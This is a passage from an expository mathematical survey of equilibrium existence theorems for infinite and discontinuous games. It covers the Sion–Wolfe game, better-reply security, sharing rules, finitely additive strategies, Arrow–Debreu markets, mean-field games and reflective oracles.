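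Since 1/3 < 3/7, the game has no value. At any profile, player 1 can deviate to earn at least 3/7, or arbitrarily close to it, and player 2 can deviate to hold player 1 to 1/3, or arbitrarily close to it. The possible gains sum to at least 2/21, so no ε-equilibrium exists for ε below 1/21. Both of our bounds use a reply just below 1/2 that a player can choose only after knowing the opponent's mixture, so whichever player commits first lets the other get closer to 1/2.

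### The game on finite grids

Restricting both players in the Sion–Wolfe game to the grid 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 gives a finite game, which has a value. Aspect and Ewerhart calculated that this value is 2/5 for every even n ≥ 4. In optimal play, both players choose 1 with probability 3/5. Player 1 divides the remaining probability equally between 0 and the last grid point below 1/2, and player 2 divides it equally between that point and 1/2.

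The value stays the same as the grid gets finer, and it lies strictly between 1/3 and 3/7. In the weak* limit, player 1 chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and player 2 chooses 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5. These strategies are not optimal in the infinite game, because player 1 could earn 3/5 against player 2's limit strategy by choosing 0, and player 2 could hold the payoff from player 1's limit strategy to 1/5 by choosing 1.

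If n = 2k + 1 is odd, no two grid points differ by exactly 1/2, so no grid point lies on the boundary line y = x + 1/2. Aspect and Ewerhart compared several ways of restoring the line to the grid.

| Grid and payoff | Value |
|---|---|
| n even, original payoff | 2/5 |
| n odd, original payoff | 3/7 |
| n odd, payoff 0 on both y = x + k/n and y = x + (k + 1)/n | 2/5 |
| n odd, boundary moved to y = x + (k + 1)/n | 1/3 |
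| n odd, boundary moved to y = x + k/n | 1/2 |

The last value lies outside the interval from 1/3 to 3/7, so the values of finite approximations need not bound those of the infinite game. The altered payoff causes this, not the grid. The infinite game with boundary y = x + α has value 1/2 for α between 1/3 and 1/2, and value 1/3 for α between 1/2 and 1. Of these games, only the one with α = 1/2 has no value.

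Aspect and Ewerhart also restricted one player at a time to an even grid with the original payoff. The value is 1/3 if only player 1 must use the grid and 3/7 if only player 2 must. In each case the unrestricted player can choose a number between 1/2 and the largest grid point below 1/2.

### Payoffs that jump in one direction

A payoff u is upper semicontinuous if its value at a point is never less than the limit of its values along a sequence converging to that point, so it can jump up at a limit but not down. A zero-sum game with such a payoff still has a value, by a theorem in Glicksberg's 1950 RAND memorandum.

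*Theorem.* Suppose players 1 and 2 choose x and y from compact metric spaces, and player 2 pays player 1 u(x, y), where u is bounded and upper semicontinuous. Then the game has a value in mixed strategies, and player 1 has an optimal mixed strategy.

We can derive this from the minimax theorem for continuous payoffs. Choose continuous functions u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … that converge pointwise to u, which is possible for any bounded upper semicontinuous function on a compact metric space. Let vₖ be the value of the game with payoff uₖ, and let μₖ and νₖ be optimal strategies for players 1 and 2. The values decrease to some limit v. Since u ≤ uₖ, player 2 can hold player 1 to at most vₖ in the original game by using νₖ, so the upper value is at most v.

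Let μ be a weak* limit of a subsequence of player 1's strategies μₖ. Whenever k ≥ j, μₖ earns at least vₖ ≥ v against every y when the payoff is uⱼ, because uⱼ ≥ uₖ. Since uⱼ is continuous, μ also earns at least v with payoff uⱼ. Letting j → ∞, μ earns at least v with payoff u by monotone convergence. Player 1 can therefore guarantee v, and the two values are equal.

Player 2 may have no optimal strategy. Suppose player 1 has a single action, and player 2 chooses y in [0, 1] and pays y if y > 0 and 1 if y = 0. This payoff is upper semicontinuous and the value is 0, but player 2 pays a positive expected amount under every strategy. The game therefore has ε-equilibria for every ε > 0 but no equilibrium. The theorem does not apply to the Sion–Wolfe payoff, which is 0 on the line y = x, −1 on one side of it and 1 on the other, and so is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous.

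### Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions

With more players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero, an upward jump in one player's payoff no longer means a downward jump in another's. In 1986 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin gave conditions for an equilibrium to exist that cover many economic models. Their theorem on pure strategies still applies Kakutani's theorem to the best-response map.

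*Theorem (Dasgupta and Maskin).* Suppose each strategy set is a nonempty compact convex subset of Euclidean space, and each payoff uᵢ is upper semicontinuous in the whole profile and quasi-concave in player i's own strategy. If each player's maximum payoff vᵢ(x₋ᵢ) is lower semicontinuous in the opponents' strategies, meaning that it can jump down at a limit but not up, then the game has a pure equilibrium.

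Best responses exist because an upper semicontinuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. To show that the best-response map has a closed graph, suppose that xₖ → x, yₖ → y and each xₖ is a best response to yₖ. Then uᵢ(x, y) is at least the upper limit of uᵢ(xₖ, yₖ) = vᵢ(yₖ), which is at least vᵢ(y) because vᵢ is lower semicontinuous. So x is a best response to y.

For mixed strategies, take each action set to be a closed interval and the payoffs to be bounded. Dasgupta and Maskin make three further assumptions:

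- The sum of all the players' payoffs is upper semicontinuous.
- A player's payoff is continuous except where the player's action aᵢ and some opponent's action aⱼ satisfy one of finitely many equations aⱼ = f(aᵢ), in which f is continuous and one-to-one.
- Each payoff is weakly lower semicontinuous in the player's own action. At an action where it can jump, some weighted average of its lower limits from the left and from the right is at least the payoff at the action itself, and the same weights work for all the opponents' actions that cause a jump there.

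Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, explains how the assumptions work together. The third assumption ensures that a player loses very little by spreading the probability of an action over a tiny interval next to it. The second ensures that a strategy without point masses earns a payoff that varies continuously with the opponents' strategies. Each player can therefore secure nearly the current payoff even if the opponents change their strategies slightly. The first assumption rules out limits at which some player's payoff drops and no player's rises. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that, under these assumptions, any weak* limit of equilibria on finer and finer grids is an equilibrium.

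The Sion–Wolfe game satisfies the first two assumptions because its payoffs sum to zero and jump only along two lines. The third assumption fails at (1, 1), where both players receive 0 and either would receive −1 by moving slightly lower. In the shop example, the third assumption fails for shop 2, whose share drops from 0.5 to 0.2 when it moves slightly to the right of 0.8.

In 1987 Leo Simon weakened the first assumption, requiring only that whenever some player's payoff jumps down at a limit, another player's jumps up, even if by a smaller amount.

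### Better-reply security

Two firms sell the same good at zero cost and choose prices in [0, 1]. A single customer buys one unit from the cheaper firm and tosses a coin if the prices are equal. If one firm charges a positive price p, the other wants to charge just under p, so it has no best response. The best-response map has empty values almost everywhere, yet (0, 0) is an equilibrium.

Reny's *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1999) proves an existence theorem for games with discontinuous payoffs. Player i can secure a payoff β at the profile x if some strategy earns player i at least β against all opponents' choices in a neighborhood of x₋ᵢ. A limit payoff at x is a vector α = (α₁, …, αₙ) to which the payoffs converge along some sequence, or net, of profiles converging to x. The game is better-reply secure if, for every x that is not an equilibrium and every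 limit payoff α at x, some player i can secure more than αᵢ at x.

*Theorem (Reny).* A better-reply secure game has a pure equilibrium if its strategy sets are compact and convex and each player's payoff is bounded and quasi-concave in their own strategy.

In the pricing game, the firms' payoffs always sum to the lower price m, which varies continuously, so any limit payoffs also sum to m. If m > 0, one firm has a limit payoff of at most m/2. That firm can secure more by charging slightly less than m, because it stays cheaper if the other firm's price changes slightly. If one price is 0 and the other is p > 0, both limit payoffs are 0, and the firm that charges 0 can secure almost p. The game is therefore better-reply secure. Which firm can improve may depend on the limit payoffs. When both prices are close to 1/2, for example, a price cut helps mainly the firm that is not selling.

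The fixed-point argument is clearest in symmetric games. Suppose two players choose from the same compact convex set X, and the payoff u(w, z) from playing w against z is quasi-concave in w. Suppose also that whenever (z, z) is not an equilibrium, there is a strategy w such that u(w, z′) > u(z′, z′) for every z′ close to z. Michael Baye, Guoqiang Tian and Jianxin Zhou proved in 1993 that such a game has a symmetric equilibrium.

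If it had none, every z would have such a strategy w and such a neighbourhood. By compactness, finitely many of the neighbourhoods cover X. Let w₁, …, wₘ be the corresponding strategies, and let β₁, …, βₘ be continuous nonnegative weights that sum to one, each zero outside its own neighbourhood. The function

b(z) = β₁(z)w₁ + … + βₘ(z)wₘ

maps the convex hull of w₁, …, wₘ continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point z*. Every wⱼ with positive weight at z* earns more than z* does against z*. By quasi-concavity, their weighted average also earns more. But that average is z* itself, which is a contradiction.

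According to Reny, nearly all recent proofs follow the same plan. They assume no equilibrium exists, combine better replies into a single map b, and find a fixed point at which some player's strategy would be strictly better than itself. Because b takes its values in a finite-dimensional set, the strategy space need not be locally convex. Reny's theorem does not need local convexity either.

For mixed strategies we can use Nash's theorem instead. Suppose a game with compact action spaces and bounded payoffs is better-reply secure in mixed strategies but has no equilibrium. The limit payoffs at a mixed profile m form a compact set, and for each of them some player has a strategy that secures more. Finitely many of these strategies are therefore enough to include a profitable deviation from every profile near m. Since the set of mixed profiles is compact, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover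 it. We therefore obtain a finite list of mixed strategies for each player such that, at every profile, some listed strategy is a profitable deviation. If the players may choose only from their lists, the game is finite and has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Averaging the listed strategies with the equilibrium probabilities gives a mixed profile of the original game from which no listed strategy is a profitable deviation, which is a contradiction.

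An auction shows why better-reply security compares secured payoffs with limit payoffs. Two bidders have private values drawn independently and uniformly from [1, 3]. The higher bid wins, the winner pays it, and a coin decides ties. Suppose both bid 1 − 1/n when their value is at most 2, and 1 when it is higher. Each then expects 5/8 + 1/(8n), which converges to 5/8 as n grows. At the limit strategies both always bid 1, and each expects 1/2, because the coin now decides the winner even when one value is above 2 and the other is below. Both payoffs jump down, so Simon's condition fails. But a bidder can secure 3/4 by always bidding 9/8, more than the limit payoff of 5/8. Reny proved that a large class of first-price auctions is better-reply secure.

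The condition is harder to check in mixed strategies than in pure ones. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, points out that the Sion–Wolfe game is zero-sum and that each player can secure nearly the current payoff at every pure profile. This must fail at some mixed profiles, because otherwise Reny's theorem would give an equilibrium, and the game has none. Carmona also gives two games with quasi-concave payoffs that have no pure ε-equilibrium for small ε. In the first, every player can secure nearly the current payoff, and the second satisfies Simon's condition, so neither condition is enough by itself.

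Paulo Monteiro and Frank Page found a stronger condition in 2007 that involves only pure profiles. For each action a and each ε > 0, the player must have one replacement action that, against every choice of the opponents, earns at least what a earns there, less ε, and still does so if the opponents deviate slightly. This condition and an upper semicontinuous payoff sum together guarantee a mixed equilibrium. The condition fails in the Sion–Wolfe game for player 2's action 1. For small ε, a replacement must beat every x strictly between 1/2 and 1, as action 1 does. Only action 1 itself does this, but it ties with x = 1/2 and loses to every x slightly below 1/2.

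Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, changed the Sion–Wolfe payoff at the single point (1, 0) from 1 to 0. The new game has an equilibrium in which both players choose 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, and player 1 receives 1/3. Boudreau and Schwartz use Monteiro and Page's condition to explain why this equilibrium exists, but the altered game still violates the condition at player 2's action 1. The equilibrium is nevertheless correct, as computing the payoff of every deviation shows.

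Later theorems allow the securing strategy to vary with the opponents' choices, first among finitely many strategies and then among infinitely many. Reny's 2020 article combines these conditions into one, which Nessah and Tazdaït have since weakened.

### Endogenous sharing rules

When two firms charge the same price, customers are indifferent between them, so splitting the customers equally is an arbitrary modelling choice. In 1990 Leo Simon and William Zame proposed treating the payoffs at such points as part of the solution.

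Let Φ(x) be the set of limit payoffs at x, and let co Φ(x) be its convex hull. Where payoffs are continuous, co Φ(x) contains only the payoff vector at x. Simon and Zame proved that if the players have compact metric action spaces and bounded payoffs, we can choose a payoff vector from co Φ(x) at every x, measurably in x, so that the resulting game has a mixed equilibrium. In the shop example, changing the payoffs at (0.8, 0.8) from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) is enough. Customers to the left of 0.8 then go to shop 1 and the others to shop 2, and (0.8, 0.8) is an equilibrium.

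We can find a sharing rule for the Sion–Wolfe game from its even grids. We change the payoff to −1/2 at (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2), and to 1 at (1/2, 1). All three points lie on the boundary lines, and the new payoffs are averages of limits there. The weak* limits of the grid strategies then form an equilibrium in which player 1 receives 2/5. If we use −1 instead of −1/2 at the first two points, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 plays 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, player 2 plays 1/2 and 1 with the same probabilities, and the value is 1/3. The value therefore depends on the sharing rule. Boudreau and Schwartz's change is not a sharing rule, because it alters the payoff at (1, 0), where the original payoff is continuous.

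Khan and colleagues object that a sharing rule can hide a dominant action. In an example they adapt from Stinchcombe, two players choose numbers x and y in [0, 1]. Player 2 receives y if y > 0, and 2 if y = 0. Player 1 receives x if x > 0. If x = 0, player 1 receives 2 when y = 0 and nothing otherwise. The action 0 is dominant for player 2, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0), where both receive 2. But x and y are limit payoffs everywhere. If the sharing rule uses them throughout, both players choose 1 and receive 1, although 1 is strictly dominated for player 2 in the original game.

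They add that an auction's tie-breaking rule may be part of the game, so that changing it means studying a different auction. This objection is weaker where the rule makes no difference, as Matthew Jackson and Jeroen Swinkels proved in 2005 for a large class of private-value auctions. Where the tie-breaking rule is unspecified, as with indifferent customers, Simon and Zame's approach fits the model better than an equal split.

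Bich and Laraki (2012), in *A Unified Approach to Equilibrium Existence in Discontinuous Strategic Games*, prove that several relaxed kinds of equilibrium exist in discontinuous games. They use these results to extend and unify earlier ones, including Reny's.

### Finitely additive strategies

All these theorems keep the usual definition of a mixed strategy and restrict or change the payoffs. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe instead change the definition of a mixed strategy. An ordinary probability measure is countably additive: the probability of the union of a sequence of disjoint sets is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive probability needs to satisfy this only for finitely many sets, but it assigns a probability to every subset. For example, it can give probability 0 to each positive integer and 1 to the set of all positive integers. A player using this strategy chooses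 a number larger than any given integer with probability 1.

*Theorem (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe).* Every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies.

The theorem allows any set of players and any nonempty action sets, and it does not require a topology or measurable payoffs. An equilibrium is a finitely additive probability μ on the set A of all action profiles. The players choose independently, so for two players

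μ(B × C) = μ₁(B)μ₂(C)

for all sets B and C of actions, and similarly for more. No player can gain by switching to a pure action.

The proof uses the main idea of the second proof for continuous games, which finds an equilibrium through finite lists of deviations, but with a stronger topology. In this topology, finitely additive probabilities converge if the probability of every subset converges, or equivalently if the integral of every bounded function does. As in the weak* topology, the set of all finitely additive probabilities is compact because each condition that defines one involves the probabilities of only finitely many sets.

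Suppose there are finitely many players. For each player i, let Fᵢ be a finite set of actions, and let ε > 0. Let E(F, ε) be the closure of the set of all mixed ε-equilibria of finite games in which each player's action set contains Fᵢ. This set is nonempty by Nash's theorem. As before, any finitely many of these sets have a common point, because we can take the union of each player's sets Fᵢ and the smallest ε. By compactness, all the sets then have a common point μ.

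To check that μ is an equilibrium, let b be any action of player i and choose F so that Fᵢ contains b. Every ε-equilibrium used to form E(F, ε) gives player i at least the payoff from b minus ε. Player i's payoff and the payoff from b are both integrals of bounded functions of the action profile, so the inequality also holds for μ. It holds for every ε > 0, so b is not a profitable deviation. The players' strategies also remain independent in the limit, because multiplication of finitely many numbers is continuous.

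In the shop example, shop 1's equilibrium strategy gives probability 1 to every interval (0.8 − ε, 0.8) and probability 0 to the point 0.8, while shop 2 chooses 0.8. Shop 1's payoff is 0.8 and shop 2's is 0.2.

### The order of integration

In Wald's game, the expected payoff from finitely additive strategies can depend on the order of integration. Suppose each player's strategy gives every integer probability zero. For any fixed integer of player 2, player 1 wins with probability one. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore 1 if we average over player 1's integer first and player 2's second, and −1 in the opposite order. Fubini's theorem rules this out for countably additive measures and bounded measurable payoffs, but it fails here.

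The individual strategies determine the probability of every product set B × C, but not the probability that player 1's integer is larger, because the pairs for which it is larger do not form a finite union of product sets. For each number r from −1 to 1, some independent joint probability gives player 1 the payoff r. All of these are equilibria, because a player who deviates to a particular integer loses with probability one and receives −1, the lowest possible payoff. The definition allows only pure deviations, because the payoff from another finitely additive strategy would depend on how we combined it with the opponent's strategy.

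Khan and colleagues narrow the choice by considering only limits of equilibria along sequences of finite games whose action sets eventually contain any given action. In Wald's game, player 1's limit payoff can only be 1, 0 or −1, depending on whose finite set contains the larger integer. In the Sion–Wolfe game, it depends on whose finite set comes closer to 1/2 from below. Player 1 receives 2/5 if the two sets are the same and 1/3 if player 2's set comes closer. If player 1's set comes closer, the same calculation gives 3/7. Every limit payoff lies between 1/3 and 3/7, because the finite sets eventually contain the actions that both players need to guarantee these bounds.

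Earlier authors either overlooked the problem of the order of integration or could not avoid it. In 1950 Samuel Karlin claimed that every bounded measurable zero-sum game on the unit square has a finitely additive equilibrium. His argument let each player average in a convenient order. In Wald's game, each player would average over the opponent's integer first, and both would expect −1, although their payoffs sum to zero. Khan and colleagues refute Karlin's claim with a variant of this game in which larger numbers earn slightly more.

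Other authors restricted the payoffs so that the order of integration does not matter. Harris and colleagues showed that this leads back to continuous games once equivalent actions are merged. Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva instead evaluated the equilibrium by the highest payoff compatible with the strategies and deviations by the lowest. Under this definition, two firms with identical products can each earn the full monopoly profit, which no actual pair of prices gives them. Elena Yanovskaya, who traced Karlin's error to Fubini's theorem, assigned a midpoint payoff wherever the order matters. For the Sion–Wolfe game, this method gives the value √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, which is not among the three values that the finite games produce.

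Khan and colleagues criticise conditions such as better-reply security for excluding payoff jumps that matter to the players. Their example is a game in which both players always receive the same payoff. Player 1 chooses x in [0, 1] and one of two modes, and player 2 chooses y in [0, 1]. In the first mode both receive (2 − x)(2 − y). In the second they receive 1.5(1 + x)(1 + y) if x and y are below 1, and nothing otherwise. The only countably additive equilibrium is the first mode with x = y = 0, where both receive 4. In a finitely additive equilibrium, player 1 chooses the second mode, both choose numbers arbitrarily close to 1 but below it, and both receive 6. Ordinary strategies can nearly reach this outcome, which weakens the example. If player 1 chooses the second mode and both choose 1 − δ for a small δ > 0, neither can gain more than 3δ by deviating, and both receive almost 6.

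Another advantage of countably additive strategies is that a player can carry them out with a random device. No device can draw an integer so that every integer has probability zero, and proving that such a probability exists on all subsets of the integers requires a form of the axiom of choice. For auctions and price competition, Reny's theorem gives equilibria in ordinary strategies without changing the payoffs. Khan and colleagues prefer to interpret a finitely additive strategy as a description of what happens in large finite games.

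The Sion–Wolfe game shows why that reading matters. Different finite action sets give different values, so Aspect and Ewerhart conclude that finite approximations are unreliable for analysing the infinite game. They also do not count finitely additive strategies as a solution of the original game. Khan and colleagues conclude from similar calculations that the infinite game is incomplete until we specify which finite games it represents. If the unit interval stands for prices in cents, both firms have the same grid and the symmetric calculation applies. If the interval is meant literally as a continuum, the finite games describe a different situation, and the gap between 1/3 and 3/7 is a property of the game itself.

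## Other equilibrium proofs built on the same argument

Nash's and Glicksberg's existence proofs use the same argument. We choose a convex set of candidates and a topology that makes it compact, show that the best-response map has a closed graph and nonempty convex values, and apply a fixed-point theorem. The candidates need not be strategy profiles. They can include prices, or distributions of a whole population, as long as every fixed point is an equilibrium. Debreu called Kakutani's theorem "the most powerful tool for proofs of existence in economics".

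The difficulty is usually in choosing the topology. As with mixed strategies, a coarser topology makes it easier for the set of candidates to be compact but harder for the graph to be closed, because there are more limits to check.

| Problem | Candidates | Topology | Hard step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible strategies depend on the other players | Strategy profiles | Euclidean | Closed graph |
| Private information | Joint distributions of a player's information and action | Weak* | Continuity of expected payoffs |
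| A continuum of players | Distributions over paths | Weak convergence | Continuity of the feasible set |
| Perfect equilibrium | Strategies that include given mistakes | Any that makes strategies compact and payoffs continuous | Allowing for every mistake at once |
| Programs that predict one another | Lists of probabilities | Convergence of each entry | Finding a suitable map |
| Stationary strategies in stochastic games | Functions from states to payoffs | Weak* | Fails: values not convex, graph not closed |
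| Pure strategies in quantum games | Reversible operations on a quantum state | Euclidean | Fails: candidates not convex |

### Feasible sets that depend on other players

In the games that Debreu studied in 1952, the other players' choices determine which strategies a player may use. Let C(y) be the set of a player's feasible strategies when the opponents choose y. At an equilibrium, each player's strategy is feasible and earns at least as much as any other feasible strategy.

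Suppose that C has a closed graph and nonempty convex values, and that the player's payoff u is continuous, and quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. To show that the best-response map has a closed graph, let xₖ → x and yₖ → y, where each xₖ is optimal in C(yₖ). Then x lies in C(y) because C has a closed graph. To show that x is optimal, take any z in C(y). We can't compare xₖ with z, because z may not be feasible when the opponents choose yₖ. But if C is also lower hemicontinuous, there are points zₖ in C(yₖ) that converge to z. Then

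u(xₖ, yₖ) ≥ u(zₖ, yₖ),

and in the limit u(x, y) ≥ u(z, y). The rest of the proof is the same as for ordinary games. Debreu's own version used the theorem of Eilenberg and Montgomery, so it needed only contractible sets in place of convex ones.

An equilibrium can fail to exist if the constraint map is not lower hemicontinuous. Suppose player 1 chooses x in [0, 1] and receives x, but must choose x = 0 whenever player 2 chooses y > 0. This constraint map has a closed graph and convex values. Player 2's best response is y = x, so an equilibrium requires x = y. But player 1's best response is 1 if y = 0 and 0 if y > 0, so no equilibrium exists.

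*Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) applied this kind of game, called an abstract economy in the paper, to markets. Producers choose what to make, and consumers choose what to buy within budgets that depend on prices. An additional player chooses a price vector p, whose entries are nonnegative and sum to one, and receives p · z, where the excess demand z lists total demand minus total supply for each good. Since consumers cannot spend more than their incomes, p · z ≤ 0 at any equilibrium of the game. The price player cannot gain by switching to another price vector q, so q · z ≤ p · z ≤ 0 for every q. Setting q to 1 for one good and 0 for the others shows that demand for that good does not exceed supply, and the same holds for every good.

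The hard step is the lower hemicontinuity of the budget sets, which can fail when a consumer's income falls to zero. Suppose Ann owns one loaf of bread and wants only bread, while Ben owns one loaf and one bottle of wine and wants only wine. Let bread cost t and wine 1 − t. If 0 < t < 1, Ben's income is 1 and he demands 1/(1 − t) bottles, but only one exists. If t = 1, wine is free and he wants an unlimited amount. If t = 0, Ann's income is zero but bread is free, so she wants an unlimited amount too. So no prices clear the market. Lower hemicontinuity fails at t = 0 because Ann can afford at most one loaf at every positive t but any amount of bread at t = 0.

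Arrow and Debreu avoided this problem in their first theorem by assuming that everyone starts with a positive quantity of every good for sale. Every income is then positive, so if a consumer can afford a bundle, a slightly smaller one costs strictly less than the income and is still affordable after a small change in prices. The budget map is therefore lower hemicontinuous. If Ann also owns a small quantity ε of wine, the market balances at a bread price of t = ε/(1 + ε), where Ann buys both loaves and Ben buys all the wine. This price tends to zero as ε → 0.

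### Private information

In a Bayesian game, player i's strategy is a function from private types tᵢ to mixed actions. With a continuum of types, the set of such functions is not compact in the norm topologies. In 1985 Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber described a strategy by the joint distribution of the player's type and action, called a distributional strategy. The distribution of types is given, so player i's distributional strategies are the probability measures on pairs (tᵢ, aᵢ) that have this distribution of types. They form a convex set, which is weak* compact if the actions form a compact metric space and the types form a complete separable metric space. The conditional distribution of the action given the type recovers the original strategy.

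Expected payoffs are linear in each player's measure, so the best responses form convex sets. The hard step is showing that expected payoffs are jointly continuous. Milgrom and Weber assumed that the joint distribution of types is absolutely continuous with respect to the product of the players' individual type distributions, so any event that would have probability zero if the types were independent also has probability zero under their actual distribution. The joint distribution then has a density f, and a player's expected payoff in a two-player game is the integral of u(t₁, t₂, a₁, a₂) f(t₁, t₂) over the two players' measures. We can approximate this integrand by a finite sum of products in which each factor involves only one player's type and action. As in Glicksberg's theorem, each factor's expected value converges, so the payoffs converge. The approximation only has to be good on average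 over types, because strategies cannot change the distribution of types. Milgrom and Weber also assumed that payoffs are continuous in the actions, uniformly over types outside a set of small probability.

The condition on types holds when types are independent, and whenever there are only countably many of them. It fails if Alice and Bob both see the same random number t in [0, 1], because their pair of types then always lies on the diagonal of the square, which has probability zero under independence. Suppose Alice prefers the concert and Bob prefers the lecture, but they want to go together. If both go to the concert when the k-th binary digit of t is 0 and to the lecture when it is 1, they always meet, so this is an equilibrium for every k. As k grows, the joint distribution of t and each person's action converges weak* to that of a fair coin toss independent of t. But if both toss fair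 coins independently, Alice's expected payoff is 1 from the concert and only 1/2 from the lecture, so her only best response is the concert. The limit of these equilibria is therefore not an equilibrium, so the best-response graph is not closed.

This game still has equilibria, for example both always going to the concert. But in 2003 Robert Simon published a three-player game with private information and two actions per player that has no equilibrium in measurable strategies.

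### A continuum of players

Suppose a continuum of people start at 0 on a line and move for one unit of time at speed at most 1. Each person's payoff is the squared distance between their final position and the average final position m. If m < 0, the best final position is 1, and if m > 0, it is −1. If m = 0, both are optimal. The map from m to the possible averages of optimal positions is therefore a threshold map that sends negative m to {1}, positive m to {−1}, and 0 to [−1, 1]. Its fixed point is 0, where half the people go to 1 and half to −1.

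This is a simple mean-field game. In the general version, each person controls a random path, and their motion and rewards depend on the distribution of everyone's positions, which no single person can affect. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, and independently Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, introduced these games as models of large populations. Given a distribution μ over paths, let Φ(μ) be the set of path distributions that result when a person responds optimally to μ. An equilibrium is a fixed point of Φ.

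Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems*, used the same argument to prove that a mean field equilibrium exists. When the coefficients of the motion are bounded and the action set is compact, his candidates are the distributions over continuous paths that have the given starting distribution, satisfy a moment bound, and satisfy a condition limiting how fast the paths can move. This set is convex, and it is compact under weak convergence.

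To make the values of Φ convex, Lacker lets a person choose a probability distribution over actions at every moment, a device from control theory that corresponds to mixed strategies. Each choice gives a joint distribution of actions and path, and the expected reward is linear in this distribution. But μ affects the motion and so determines which joint distributions are possible, as in Debreu's games. The hard step is again lower hemicontinuity. Suppose μₖ → μ, and consider a joint distribution that is possible under μ. If the actions and random noise stay the same but the position follows the equation of motion with μₖ, the new paths converge to the original ones, because the coefficients are Lipschitz in the position and continuous in μ. The maximum theorem then shows that the set of optimal joint distributions is upper hemicontinuous in μ, and the Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives a fixed point.

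Lacker handles unbounded coefficients and actions by truncating them and taking limits, assuming that the cost of a large action grows faster than the rewards can. He then shows that a person can replace random actions with a rule that depends only on time and current position, provided the attainable combinations of drift, squared volatility and reward form a convex set, where any lower reward also counts as attainable. The new rule earns at least as much and leaves the distribution of positions at each time unchanged, so everyone still responds optimally. Lacker notes that the theorem gives little insight into how to compute the equilibrium.

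### Perfect equilibrium in infinite games

Simon and Stinchcombe's definition of perfect equilibrium requires the opponents' small mistakes to give positive probability to every nonempty open set of actions, but Flesch and colleagues show that this can leave out important mistakes. In one of their examples, two players choose numbers in [0, 1], and both receive 1 if both choose 1 and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to choose uniformly at random. This equilibrium meets the definition because uniform mistakes give positive probability to every nonempty open set but zero probability to the number 1. If the opponent chooses exactly 1 with any positive probability, the only best response is 1.

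Under their definition, an equilibrium σ is perfect if, for every profile τ of mistakes, there are profiles arbitrarily close to σ that give positive probability to every set of actions that has positive probability under τ, and best responses to these profiles that are also arbitrarily close to σ.

To prove existence, Flesch and colleagues assume that the strategy profiles form a compact convex set in a locally convex space and that payoffs are continuous and linear in each player's strategy. Fix τ and ε, and require each player i to use a strategy of the form

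(1 − ε)κᵢ + ετᵢ,

where the player is free to choose κᵢ. These strategies form a compact convex set, so the Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives an equilibrium of the restricted game. By linearity, each κᵢ in it is a best response in the original game to the profile actually played. As ε → 0, a subnet of these equilibria converges, and the profiles κ converge to the same limit. This limit passes the test for τ.

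The hard step is to find one profile that passes the test for every τ, because there may be no single strategy that includes all possible mistakes. On [0, 1], for example, a measure can give positive probability to at most countably many points. The profiles that pass the test for a given τ form a closed set. The average of finitely many profiles of mistakes gives positive probability to every set that any of them does, so a profile that passes the test for the average also passes it for each of them. Any finite number of the closed sets therefore have a common point, and by compactness all of them do.

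The theorem also covers finitely additive strategies when payoffs are uniform limits of finite linear combinations of indicator functions of product sets. In another example from the paper, player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses a positive integer n. Player 2 pays 1/n to player 1 if player 1 chooses T and receives 1/n from player 1 otherwise. No countably additive equilibrium exists, because T is always better for player 1, and player 2 then wants ever larger integers. If player 2 uses a finitely additive strategy that gives each integer probability zero, both players expect zero, and the strategies form an equilibrium whenever player 1 plays T with probability at least 1/2. Only the equilibria in which player 1 always plays T are perfect, because any mistake by player 2 that gives some integer positive probability makes T strictly better.

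### Programs that predict one another

Two deterministic programs cannot play matching pennies while each predicts the other perfectly, since one of them would always want to change its choice. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this contradiction by letting programs toss coins and consult an oracle. For a program M and a rational number p, a reflective oracle returns 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p and 0 if the probability is below p. At exactly p it may answer randomly. To prove that such an oracle exists, they apply Fan's theorem to pairs of lists. One list contains the probability that the oracle returns 1 on each question (M, p), and the other the probability that each program returns 1. All entries lie in [0, 1], so the set of pairs is convex, and it is compact under convergence of each entry. The set-valued map revises the oracle's answers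 by the threshold rule above, and each program's probability according to its next step of computation. Each condition involves only a few entries, so the graph is closed. A fixed point gives a reflective oracle, and the argument also covers programs that may never halt.

A reflective oracle gives a Nash equilibrium when the players ask it suitable questions. Suppose each player has actions 0 and 1 and payoffs in [0, 1]. Let program Eᵢ return 1 with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is player i's expected gain from action 1 over action 0, given the programs of the other players. Player i asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2 and plays the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues show that the resulting mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on these questions, and that every equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs and two actions per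 player arises in this way. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same fixed-point argument for programs whose outputs come from a larger finite set.

### Stationary strategies in stochastic games

In a discounted stochastic game, the players meet repeatedly, and a state that everyone observes affects their payoffs. The current state and actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player maximises a discounted sum of payoffs. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. Equilibria in stationary strategies exist when there are finitely or countably many states. With a continuum of states they can fail to exist, but under standard assumptions there are still equilibria in strategies that depend on the past.

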